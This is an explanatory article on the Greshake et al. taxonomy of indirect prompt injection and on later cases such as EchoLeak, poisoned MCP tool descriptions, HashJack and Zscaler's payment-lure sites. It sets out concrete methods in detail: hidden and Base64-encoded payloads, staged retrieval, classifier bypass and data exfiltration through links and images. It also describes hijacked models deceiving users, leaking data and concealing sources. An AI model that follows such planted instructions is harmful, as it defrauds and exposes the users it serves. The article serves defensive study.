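# The Greshake et al. taxonomy of indirect prompt injection threats to applications built on language models

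## What indirect prompt injection is and how the 2023 study tested it

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to continue or answer whatever text it receives. The attacker writes instructions into a web page, an email or a file, without typing anything to the model directly, and the software reads them while working for somebody else. Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and four co-authors described the attack under that name in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They sorted its variants by the route the text takes to the model and by six kinds of goal an attacker may have.

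### Instructions and data in one stream

An LLM-integrated application is software in which a language model reads outside content or calls other programs on a user's behalf. Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in early 2023, could search the web and read the page open in the user's browser. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, draws on files besides the one a programmer is editing. An agent is an LLM-integrated application that takes several steps towards a goal with little supervision. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) notes that an agent on the web navigates pages and selects tools, so hostile text can change its actions as well as its answers.

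All these applications combine the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far and whatever the application has fetched into the context, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. The developer may trust these parts to very different degrees, but they become a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model computes with), and the architecture does not strictly separate commands from other material. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the network process the whole sequence.

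In a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives a simple example. A recruiter's system gives a model instructions for scoring CVs, followed by each candidate's CV. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

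Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Simon Willison (2022) hoped for an equivalent in language models, but by April 2023 he had concluded that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. OpenAI already had one model that took "instruction" and "input" as separate parameters, and attackers could still inject instructions through the input. David C thinks the comparison with SQL is harmful because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix. Unlike a database, a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token.

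Developers can mark the boundary in the text with delimiters or with labels that give each passage a role, such as "user" or "tool". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these markings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. One reason may be that style affects how models identify the source of a passage more than labels do. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent that source. Injected text that imitated a trusted role was represented in the same region as that role, whatever its label. The degree of confusion, measured before the model produced any tokens, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

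### From direct to indirect injection

In the earliest public examples of prompt injection, the attacker was the person using the model. In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt, even when the request warned that the text might contain such tricks. Willison named the problem "prompt injection" the next day and showed that a similar trick made the model reveal its own instructions. Within days, people on Twitter used both tricks on a recruitment startup's bot. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, then studied the two effects on GPT-3 under the names "goal hijacking" and "prompt leaking", and found that simple handcrafted inputs could produce either one.

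In each of these cases the attacker is the person typing to the model. This is direct prompt injection, and the developer usually has the most to lose, because their instructions may leak or their bot may embarrass them. In indirect prompt injection, the person typing is innocent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent that works on it, and an external source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of that source and tries to get the agent to follow instructions from it, although the source has no authority to direct the agent.

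Greshake and colleagues cited earlier work by Perez and Ribeiro. When they reported their results to OpenAI and Microsoft, they considered it a grey area whether they had found a new vulnerability, since people already knew that prompts steer language models. Their contribution was to ask who besides the user could deliver the prompt, and how that would affect security once the model had access to tools and private data.

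One of their demonstrations on Bing Chat shows the whole path:

1. The attacker places a payload, the text that carries the attacker's instructions, on a web page in a font of size zero. Visitors see nothing. The attacker need not own the site, since a comment on someone else's page would do.
2. A user opens the page in Microsoft's Edge browser and starts a conversation with Bing Chat in the sidebar. The question can be about anything.
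3. The application copies content from the open page into the model's context, payload included.
4. The model follows the payload. It keeps up a friendly conversation while trying to learn the user's real name.
5. Once it has the name, the model offers a link with the name built into the address. If the user clicks, the name goes to the attacker's server. Security researchers call this exfiltration, the sending of a victim's data out to the attacker.

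The last step depends on a person only because Bing Chat had few tools. An application that can fetch web addresses or send email could contact the attacker by itself. Kaplan (2023), in *Compromising Real-World LLM-Integrated Applications with Indirect Prompt Injection*, a class presentation on the paper, accordingly describes two ways the attack can end, through other programs or through the user. The attack can also fail earlier if the model doesn't follow a payload in its context, which is why *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as distinct events.

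### The paper and its test beds

The paper's first version, "More than you've asked for", came out in February 2023. The researchers mostly used mock applications, but they also tested Copilot and simulated retrieval in ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT an article with a request for pirate speech buried in the middle, and it answered in a pirate accent from then on. They conceded that they could not check whether deployed products were vulnerable. After the preprint appeared, they got access to Bing Chat and the attack worked there too, according to Vice's early March article *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. Microsoft replied that the technique was viable only in the preview version of Edge and that it was taking action to protect customers.

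A revision in May 2023 gave the paper its present title and added results on Bing Chat and GPT-4. Greshake's team presented the work at the Black Hat security conference that summer, and Willison called the paper the most thorough review of prompt injection he had seen. The final version appeared on 30 November 2023 at AISec, a workshop on AI and security held in Copenhagen. The workshop programme (ACM, 2023) lists Abdelnabi as first author and the paper as winner of the best paper award.

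The mock applications were chat assistants written by Greshake et al. Each began with a prompt that listed the available tools: web search, a viewer for the current page, a URL fetcher, email, an address book and a simple memory that could persist between sessions. To use a tool, the model wrote the tool's name and an input, and the result was added to the context before the model continued. In the GPT-4 demonstrations, the researchers supplied prepared results, such as an email containing a payload, whenever the model called a tool.

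These assistants ran on two models, text-davinci-003 and the newer GPT-4. Text-davinci-003 needed ReAct prompting, in which the model writes a short "thought" before each action, and it had trouble pursuing the attacker's goal over several exchanges. Greshake et al. predicted that better models would make the attack easier. GPT-4 did well without ReAct. Although its standing instructions explicitly told it to avoid prompt injections, it followed the injected text in the published demonstrations.

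Bing Chat was the more realistic target, because Microsoft had built it and the authors could not inspect how it worked. They wrote web pages, stored them on their own computer and opened them in Edge, where the sidebar chatbot could read them. For GitHub Copilot, they put the payload in a comment in one file and opened it alongside a second file, which changed Copilot's suggestions for the second. This result was the weakest, because the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and dropped significantly when the payload was in a larger application.

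Across the demonstrations, and most clearly on Bing Chat, the injected text steered the model, often by stating only a goal and not how to pursue it. The injected text did not have to take up most of the context window, and in one test on the older model it made up only 1.8%.

The second finding was that Bing Chat's filter against direct injection blocked certain prompts when a user typed them into the chat, but not when the same text arrived on a web page. Greshake et al. attributed this to Microsoft apparently screening the user's input and the model's output, but not the outside content the model read.

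Third, the effect usually lasted for the rest of the session. Greshake told Vice that an injection stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page. The authors also suspected that a model's manipulated answers influenced its later ones, but they did not separate this from the continuing influence of the payload.

### What the tests cannot show

The paper reports no attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts in which the model does what the injected text asks. Kaplan listed this first among its weaknesses, since without rates readers have little sense of the scale of the problem. The authors had already argued that interactive attacks are hard to quantify. A user's opening question affects whether the payload takes effect, and a manipulation that works in the first answer may fail under follow-up questions. A fair measurement would need many topics, wordings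 and repeated runs. The authors left that work to others, who have since done some of it.

Greshake et al. also reported that the prompts were easy to write. Many worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little craft the prompts had needed. This makes it less likely that the published examples are rare successes selected from many failures, but it doesn't establish how reliably the attacks worked. They wrote that an attack telling Bing Chat to stop searching often succeeded, "although not consistently", which could mean nine times in ten or six.

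Several of the demonstrations depend on a user clicking a link or giving up a password, but the study included no such users, so it did not test whether people would fall for the attacks. Greshake et al. acknowledged that the model's attempts were sometimes so blatant that a user might well have become suspicious. The demonstrations show that the model will attempt fraud on an attacker's behalf, but not whether the fraud would succeed.

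The GPT-4 mock-up has a less visible weakness, which is that Greshake and colleagues passed retrieved emails, web pages and memory entries to the model as system messages. OpenAI's chat format labels every message with a role, and "system" is normally reserved for the developer's instructions. OpenAI had promoted such labels in March 2023 as a way to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections, as Vice noted, because the model could distinguish instructions from different sources. Since the attacker's text carried the developer's label, the tests cannot show whether GPT-4 would have followed the same text under a less privileged role. The findings of Ye and colleagues suggest that the label may have mattered less than it seems, though they studied later models. The objection does not apply to the Bing Chat results, because Microsoft's software put the page into the context in those tests.

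The Bing Chat tests have a different drawback as evidence, because nobody can rerun them. The researchers had no control over the model's settings, and Microsoft kept changing the product. They published their prompts and the code of the mock applications, so others can repeat the attacks on new models but not on the Bing Chat of spring 2023. They also had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, where a hijacked model could have done much more.

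Greshake et al. planted nothing on the public web, to avoid exposing other people to the attack. They cited anecdotes of people who had put instructions for Bing Chat on their personal pages and seen its answers change. In their own tests, the page was already open in the browser or they had staged its retrieval. A real attacker must first get the payload in front of the model, a step they left almost entirely untested.

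## How planted instructions reach the model

*Not What You've Signed Up For* divides the methods of delivering a payload to the model into four types: passive, active, user-driven and hidden. The paper describes each in one paragraph and calls the list a broad outline, because the methods available to an attacker depend on the application.

### Passive, active and user-driven delivery

In passive delivery, the attacker places the payload where the application may retrieve it. The attack begins when the application fetches that text in response to an ordinary user action, such as asking a question or opening a page. If the target is a search chatbot, the attacker can put the payload in a web page or social media post and use search engine optimisation to raise its ranking, which makes retrieval more likely. If the target is a programming assistant, the attacker can put the payload in a code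 package that programmers import. An application that never accesses the web is still exposed if it searches a collection of files to which the attacker can add a document.

In active delivery, the attacker sends the payload to a chosen victim, typically by email. This works only if the application processes messages from strangers. If it does so automatically, as a spam filter does, the victim does not have to do anything. Greshake and colleagues also had in mind personal assistants and email clients with built-in language models. Their one email demonstration did require the user to act, by asking a mock assistant to check for new mail. The message then made the assistant forward the payload to the user's contacts.

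In user-driven delivery, the attacker tricks the user into entering the payload. Greshake et al. cite an exploit in which a website adds a prompt to the text a visitor copies, and the visitor then pastes it all into ChatGPT without looking. An attacker could also dare people on social media to try a prompt written in a language they can't read. User-driven delivery can work even on a chatbot without web access or tools.

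This last method borders on direct injection because the payload arrives in the user's own message, though someone else wrote it. A filter on user input, like the one on Bing Chat, would at least scan it. The paper contains no test of this method.

### Hidden payloads

The hidden class covers payloads that the attacker encodes, places in an image or delivers in stages, and payloads that don't exist as text until the model runs a program that produces them. Greshake and colleagues tested all of these techniques except the last.

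The test of staged delivery used their mock search application, running on GPT-4:

1. The user asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the model searches for his birthplace.
2. The researchers return a copy of Wikipedia's article on Einstein with a short payload inserted halfway through. The payload is in a comment, which browsers don't display. It imitates OpenAI's message format, with a fake reply from the assistant followed by a fake system message. The system message reports an emergency and tells the model to search for a meaningless string of letters and digits before it answers.
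3. The model runs this search, and the researchers return the main payload, which tells it to talk like a pirate.
4. The model informs the user, correctly and in pirate dialect, that Einstein was born in Ulm.

Splitting the payload lets the attacker keep the part on the public page small. The main payload can be as long and blatant as the attacker likes, because the user never sees the page it comes from. A meaningless search term also helps, since the attacker's page would presumably be the only one to contain it. But the researchers supplied both sets of search results themselves, so the test shows only that GPT-4 would go from the first payload to the second, not that a real search engine would have returned either page.

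The researchers tested an encoded prompt on Bing Chat. They took an earlier payload, which made the chatbot slip a malicious link into its answers, and encoded it in Base64, a standard way of writing any data in 64 ordinary characters. Base64 text looks like gibberish, but anyone can decode it without a key. In front of the encoded string, they put a short line telling the model to decode it privately. They didn't tell the model to follow the decoded instructions, and were surprised when it did. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would find none in the encoded string, although the line in front of it was still in plain English.

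The image test provides the least evidence of the three. Greshake et al. couldn't access the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, so they used smaller models and published one example on LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. An instruction in the image made the model misclassify the image's contents. Older attacks on image recognition alter an image to confuse the visual part of a system, whereas this one targeted the language model behind it. Greshake et al. reported only "some success" and left it to others to make the attack more reliable and the instructions harder for people to see.

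"Hidden" describes how an attacker conceals a payload rather than how it is delivered, so it can be combined with any of the other three methods. In a real application, the Einstein payload would arrive passively, from a web page. Concealed text can also arrive by email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the person reading and, through hidden instructions, AI assistants. A prompt in a language that the user can't read is also concealed, although Greshake et al. list it under user-driven delivery. The four classes therefore overlap, and it would be clearer to treat concealment separately from the three delivery routes.

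An attacker may want to hide the payload from people or from software. An HTML comment is invisible to visitors to a web page, but a filter can read it as plain text. A block of Base64 in a visible paragraph can hide instructions from a filter, even though visitors can see the block. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), a later classification by Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, Unit 42, makes a similar division but covers only web pages. One category covers how a page embeds and conceals the payload, for instance in text of size zero, and another covers ways to get the instructions past safeguards, such as encoding or splitting them.

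### The filter dilemma

An application can screen the text it retrieves and remove any instructions before the main model reads it, but Greshake and colleagues thought that any screening model would have a weakness. One that is good at following instructions can itself be manipulated by the text it is screening. A simpler model without that training would be safer but might miss a disguised payload. They expected encoding to become more of a problem, because Bing Chat had needed an explicit request to decode the Base64 string, and future models might decode such text without being asked.

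Greshake et al. also considered a supervisor that watches for signs of an attack without reading the retrieved text. It might catch some scams, but it would probably miss a false summary, because recognising one requires reading the source, which exposes the supervisor to the planted instructions.

Google has since built something similar into its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model that checks every action the browser's agent proposes against the user's stated goal and can veto it. This model receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a page cannot hijack it directly. It avoids the dilemma by judging the proposed action rather than the content the agent has read. The 2023 objection still seems to apply, though, since an agent that merely misinforms the user proposes no action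 to veto. Chrome also runs a classifier on each page the agent sees, but Parker concedes that it cannot flag everything.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists the defences used in Google's office software, which include fixed rules (asking the user to confirm, cleaning up links), trained classifiers and defences that use language models. Google also trains its Gemini model to disregard instructions embedded in data. Gavish doesn't expect these measures to eliminate indirect injection, and writes that it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

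### EchoLeak: an email attack from arrival to data loss

A payload written in plain English can also get past a filter. Researchers at Aim Labs, then part of Aim Security, showed this with EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. Ravia (2025) gives the team's own account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

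The attack starts with an email to an employee, which can come from any address. Microsoft used classifiers to stop injections before they reached Copilot's model. The researchers got past them by phrasing the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Business emails are full of requests, so a classifier has little evidence to distinguish these instructions from ordinary ones.

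The email then sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves it as relevant. The 2023 tests had skipped this step, but Aim Labs designed its email to make retrieval more likely. Retrieval systems often turn each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. A short email has only one embedding and will be retrieved for few questions, so the researchers wrote a very long one, expecting Copilot to split it into chunks, each with its own embedding. Each part opened with a heading on a common office topic, such as leave of absence or onboarding new staff, and repeated the same instructions.

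They called this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the name for systems that look up text before answering. They were partly guessing, because Microsoft doesn't publish how Copilot's retrieval works. The technique made Copilot fetch the email in response to questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often it worked.

Once in the context, the payload told the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and build it into a web address. Getting that address to the attacker took three further tricks:

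- Copilot deleted links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links in a less common format that puts the address on a separate line.
- The researchers used this format for an image instead of a link, because a browser loads images without waiting for a click.
- Copilot's web page allowed images only from approved domains. One of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the data in the address.

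The email also included an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of the sources it cited.

Aim Labs called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. The victim does have to use Copilot, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) state in their case study, *EchoLeak*. In the 2023 paper's terms, the payload arrives actively but enters the context passively. The active class best fits attacks on software that reads every message as it arrives.

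Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details came out on 11 June. They call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system, but "weaponized" is a strong word for a demonstration by researchers, even on a live product.

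Aim Labs has also given two different answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knows, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. But the customer FAQ in Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* says organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. That setting would have blocked this route, but it would also have stopped Copilot from helping with mail from outside the company.

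### Tool descriptions and web addresses

Many agents now use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), to reach tools run by other companies. Each tool comes with a written description, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) showed that this description can contain planted instructions.

The company connected Cursor, a coding agent, to a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's private login key and a configuration file, and to pass their contents in a spare field. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog didn't display the key. In another experiment, the adding tool's description described a supposed side effect on a trusted email tool from a different provider. Cursor then sent all the user's emails to the attacker, even when the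 user had named another recipient. The attack can therefore work without the agent using the malicious tool, as long as someone has connected it.

Invariant Labs classes malicious instructions in a tool's description as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. They most resemble the passive delivery method in the 2023 taxonomy, particularly a payload in an imported code package. But the model sees the description as part of its setup, so the attacker doesn't depend on a search retrieving it. Somebody must agree to connect the tool, but this offers limited protection because the provider can change the description afterwards.

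Microsoft (2026) reports that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of business agents that year. In its example, a company has approved an outside tool that checks invoices. The tool's provider then edits the tool's description, and the agent starts attaching a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to its requests. Microsoft advises treating tool descriptions like system prompts, the developer's standing instructions, and reviewing every change to them. A poisoned description thus has a more trusted position than a poisoned web page, and the four delivery methods don't capture this difference.

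The other new route puts the payload in a web address. The part of an address after a # sign, called the fragment, normally identifies the section of a page the browser should jump to, and the browser doesn't send it to the website. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) describes how an attacker can add instructions after the # in a legitimate site's address and share the link. When a victim opens the link and asks the browser's AI assistant a question, the browser gives the assistant the full address, including the instructions. The site's owner sees no trace of the attack, because the page is unchanged and the server's logs contain only the normal address.

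HashJack worked on Perplexity's Comet, on Copilot in Microsoft's Edge and on Gemini in Chrome. Comet, which could act on its own, sent a user's account details to an outside server in the background. The other two only displayed false text and links. Edge asked for confirmation before following a link, and Chrome often turned links into Google searches. The same prompts failed on Claude for Chrome and on OpenAI's Atlas browser. Microsoft and Perplexity had fixed the problem by the time the report appeared in November 2025, but Google had classified it as intended behaviour and had not fixed it.

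HashJack is closest to user-driven delivery because the victim has to open the attacker's link, but the victim never knowingly gives the model any text. It is also hidden in an unusual sense, since servers and network security tools never receive the payload, but a user who reads the full address can see it.

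## What attackers can do with a hijacked model: the six threat categories

Once a model follows a payload, the damage depends on what the attacker wants and what the application can do. *Not What You've Signed Up For* divides attackers' aims into six categories: information gathering, fraud, malware, intrusion, manipulated content and availability. Greshake and colleagues adapted these from existing lists of computer security threats. They sorted attacks by aim rather than by technique so that the categories would still apply as techniques and models improved.

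The attacks also differ in their targets. Generic scams and disinformation target the public. Other attacks single out individuals, such as the recipient of an email or people who search for a certain topic. An attacker can also target automated systems that run with little oversight, such as a spam filter or an email client that sends messages by itself. Finally, an attacker may try to overload the service that runs the model.

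### Information gathering

Information gathering covers attacks that obtain a user's data, such as passwords, personal details or the conversation itself. The model can persuade the user to reveal the data or, if it already has access to the user's email or files, send the data out without the user's involvement. Greshake and colleagues tested the first approach on a mock application and on Bing Chat. Their scenario was a government trying to identify a journalist or whistleblower by planting the payload on pages such people are likely to visit.

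In the published Bing Chat session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked whether the user had plans for that day. When the user mentioned work, it asked what kind, and when the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked about their topics and whether they wrote under a pen name. The user eventually shared an article and the name John Smith. Bing Chat then offered a link to an exclusive online community, with an access code supposedly generated from the name. The code was the name spelled backwards, with two letters out of order.

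The code came after a # sign in the link. As with HashJack, the server would not receive that part of the address, so a script on the attacker's page would have to read it and pass it on.

If an assistant can read email, an attacker can steal data without any of this conversation, as EchoLeak showed. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes a similar attack on Google's Gemini assistant. Instructions in the subject line of an email made the assistant open a web address that contained the subject of a message the user had received.

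### Fraud

In the fraud category, the model deceives the user for the attacker's gain, for example by asking for login details or recommending a fake website. Greshake and colleagues gave Bing Chat a payload with instructions to convince users that they had won a $200 Amazon gift card and had to log in through a link to claim it. In a real attack, the page behind the link would collect the password. Bing Chat made the offer, urged the user to hurry and added a time limit that the payload had not mentioned.

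Some agents can now spend money, so a fraudster can also try to deceive the model instead of the user. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in summer 2026, describes a live website that posed as software documentation. Hidden text told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and explained how to pay. Zscaler sent its own agent to the site with a payment tool and no spending limit, but no real money. The agent paid when it ran on four of the 26 models tested, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemini family.

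In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suggests that the attackers may have chosen such small sums to stay within agents' spending limits. It is unclear whether any agent has paid outside the test. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received only larger payments, but the site also accepted cards, and card payments would not appear in the wallet.

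Zscaler found a second site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden instructions for models to treat its fake address as the authoritative one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when the real one was available for comparison. When the real site was unavailable, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake if it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it if it was the only source.

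### Malware

The malware category includes two distinct attacks. In one, the model directs users to harmful software. In the other, the payload behaves like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next.

Greshake et al. tried two ways of spreading harmful links through Bing Chat. With one payload, they instructed the chatbot to insist that users urgently confirm their Microsoft account through a link or lose access to the service. With the other, they instructed it to include a link in its ordinary answers wherever one would fit. One published answer ends with two links to real search results, followed by the attacker's link. They considered the second payload more dangerous because Bing Chat's answers normally contained links.

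Greshake et al. tested the worm on their mock email assistant, running on GPT-4. When the user asked the assistant to check for new mail, it found a party invitation from someone called Trucy. The message also contained instructions for any digital assistant reading it to send the same instructions to everyone in the address book. The assistant looked up the contacts and wrote to all three.

One of the three recipients was Trucy, and another had the user's first name, so at most one copy went to someone new. The assistant then told the user what it had done, which a real attacker would want to prevent. The researchers did not run assistants for the recipients, so they tested only the first step of the worm's spread.

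*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 controlled experiment with an email worm called Morris II. The experiment used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. An email assistant stored a poisoned message and later retrieved it while writing another email. It then copied the message's instructions into the new email, along with sensitive information from its context. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant.

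### Intrusion

Intrusion means gaining lasting access to the victim's model, or using the model to get into the systems connected to it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated remote control and persistence on the GPT-4 mock-up. Both tests started with a model that was already compromised, so they show what an attacker could do after a successful injection.

In the remote control test, the first payload was an instruction, disguised as a new software feature, to fetch updated instructions from a web address before handling each request. The user then asked for a summary of the current web page, which was about birds. The model fetched the attacker's instructions, which were to talk like a pirate, and then summarised the bird page in pirate dialect. If the model kept checking at every request, the attacker could give it new instructions at any time by editing one page. The published example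 covers only one request, so it doesn't show how long the model would have kept checking.

The persistence test used the assistant's simple memory. The compromised model saved the pirate instruction under the label "last conversation", along with a note that the conversation had been about birds. The researchers then reset the assistant, which removed the payload from its context. When the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, it retrieved the instruction and began talking like a pirate again.

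The attack on GitHub Copilot also belongs in this category, since an attacker could use it to get insecure code into a victim's program. It was much weaker inside larger programs. Greshake et al. acknowledged that anyone whose package a programmer imports can already run code on that programmer's computer. But this attack hides its payload in a comment, where automated tests cannot detect it and only a human reviewer would find it.

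Persistent memory has since become a standard feature of personal assistants. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single email could plant a false memory in one. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant stored the memory, did not mention it in its reply and acted on it in a later session. When the assistant checked mail in the background, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates fell to 75% and 48.2% when the user asked it to check.

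Five kinds of handwritten payload failed every time on both models. Zhang and colleagues succeeded by training a separate model to write the emails and testing them on a replica of a typical assistant. At least for this goal, an attacker needs more than the hasty first drafts that often worked in 2023, but can automate the extra work.

Attackers can also combine intrusion with other techniques. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman et al., 2026) divides attacks into seven stages, including persistence and remote control. Across 36 studies and incidents, the paper's abstract reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, but its introduction reports 15.

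### Manipulated content

In the categories above, the attacker gives the model a harmful side task. The manipulated content category covers attacks on the main task, such as the search or summary the user requested. Greshake and colleagues ran these demonstrations only on Bing Chat, because their mock applications did no real work that an attacker could corrupt.

One payload instructed Bing Chat to act as an amoral liar but didn't specify what to lie about. Bing Chat's answers contradicted the sources they cited or were unrelated to them. Another payload instructed it to hide that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. When asked, Bing Chat denied that he had won one. It also misrepresented an article that it summarised correctly without the payload.

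To imitate censorship, the researchers told Bing Chat to leave out anything from the New York Times and to persuade users who asked about the newspaper that it was untrustworthy. When the user asked for US headlines, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary. When the user asked about the newspaper, Bing Chat accused it of spreading misinformation. When asked for evidence, Bing Chat cited corrections the newspaper had published and a Wikipedia article on controversies about it. In one session it also cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge, which was not about the accuracy of its reporting.

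Two further payloads described the user, one as a liberal from San Francisco and the other as a conservative from Texas. Bing Chat was supposed to agree with the user's views without revealing that it knew them. The user asked how Donald Trump had handled Covid-19. With the liberal description, Bing Chat answered that critics widely saw the response as ineffective and chaotic. With the conservative one, it called the response courageous and listed CNN, the New York Times and CNBC as its sources.

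Greshake et al. also had Bing Chat promote Fujifilm cameras under the guise of neutral advice. Ordinary businesses have since used similar covert advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that 31 companies had put hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opens the user's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt, which contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

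Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this type in 60 days of email traffic and traced the trend to freely available tools for making the buttons. The 50 prompts were attempts, and Microsoft says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

### Availability

Availability attacks make an application slow, unhelpful or unusable. Greshake and colleagues tested several on Bing Chat:

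- One payload told the chatbot to do a long list of reading before each answer, including a random Wikipedia article for every letter of the alphabet. Bing Chat often timed out without answering.
- Another exploited a known fault. Bing Chat could not finish a sentence that contained a special marker for the end of a text, so the payload told it to start every sentence with that marker. Users often received links with no text.
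- Two payloads told it to stop searching the web or to give brief, uninformative answers.
- One told it to replace the letters in its search queries with lookalike characters. The queries still looked normal on the screen, but the results were useless.

The corrupted searches were harder to notice than a timeout because Bing Chat sometimes invented an answer to the original question and cited the irrelevant results. In one test, the year 2023 was the only part of the query left intact, and Bing Chat first cited a website about times and dates. Greshake et al. classed this as an availability attack rather than manipulated content because the false answers were a side effect of disabling the search.

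Greshake et al. also recognised that an attacker might want to burden the service rather than its users. Limits on the length of inputs or conversations might not prevent this, since a short payload can contain an instruction to keep repeating a task.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, developed such an attack for reasoning models, which generate long and often hidden reasoning before they answer. The attacker adds a decoy problem to a page that the model will read, with instructions to solve it without mentioning it in the answer. The problems that are hardest for humans are not always the most effective decoys. Three models used about 21,000 tokens on average for a Sudoku puzzle, but about 9,000 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

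On a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the attack increased the number of hidden reasoning tokens by up to 46 times while the answers stayed correct. The application's operator typically pays for those tokens, and a user with a flat-rate subscription would notice at most a delay.

### How much the attacker had to specify

In several of the 2023 tests, the attacker needed only to state a goal. Greshake and colleagues report that the payload in the journalist's session told Bing Chat to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but suggested no topics or techniques. Bing Chat moved the conversation from the weather to pen names without further instructions. When another payload told it to get the user to follow a link, it described the link as an urgent security update for Microsoft's browser that would protect the user from hackers. Scammers commonly use the same combination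 of urgency, official authority and apparent helpfulness. The descriptions of liberal and conservative users didn't mention any political issue, yet the bias often appeared across different topics.

The likely reason is that a language model produces text that fits its context. If the context describes a bot with a secret plan to make someone click a link, scam language is a plausible continuation. Greshake et al. cite earlier evidence that models can infer goals and stay in character when given a persona. An attacker can therefore get persuasion tailored to each victim without knowing anything about them or seeing the conversation. A conventional phishing email can't adapt this way because its text is fixed before the victim reads it.

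However, the published prompts are often more detailed than this finding suggests. The prompt for obtaining the user's name specifies the format of the link and gives an example of how to disguise it. The gift-card prompt supplies the false story, and the worm prompt is a numbered list of steps. Bing Chat mainly added the conversation around these instructions.

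## How well the categories fit the attacks measured since

The 2023 demonstrations showed that attacks in all six categories were possible, but the study included no success rates and no attacks planted on the public web. Researchers have since searched the web for instructions that other people planted, and a competition has offered prize money to anyone who could hijack newer models.

### What people plant on the web

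Soheil Khodayari and three co-authors made the most detailed count, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection across 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. More than half of the matches were innocent, because tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Injections found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387.

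The authors labelled each injection by its apparent purpose. The last column gives the nearest category in the 2023 taxonomy.

| Purpose | Injections | Nearest 2023 category |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Availability |
| Protecting the site's content from AI | 4,093 | None |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | None |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Unclear |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | Manipulated content |
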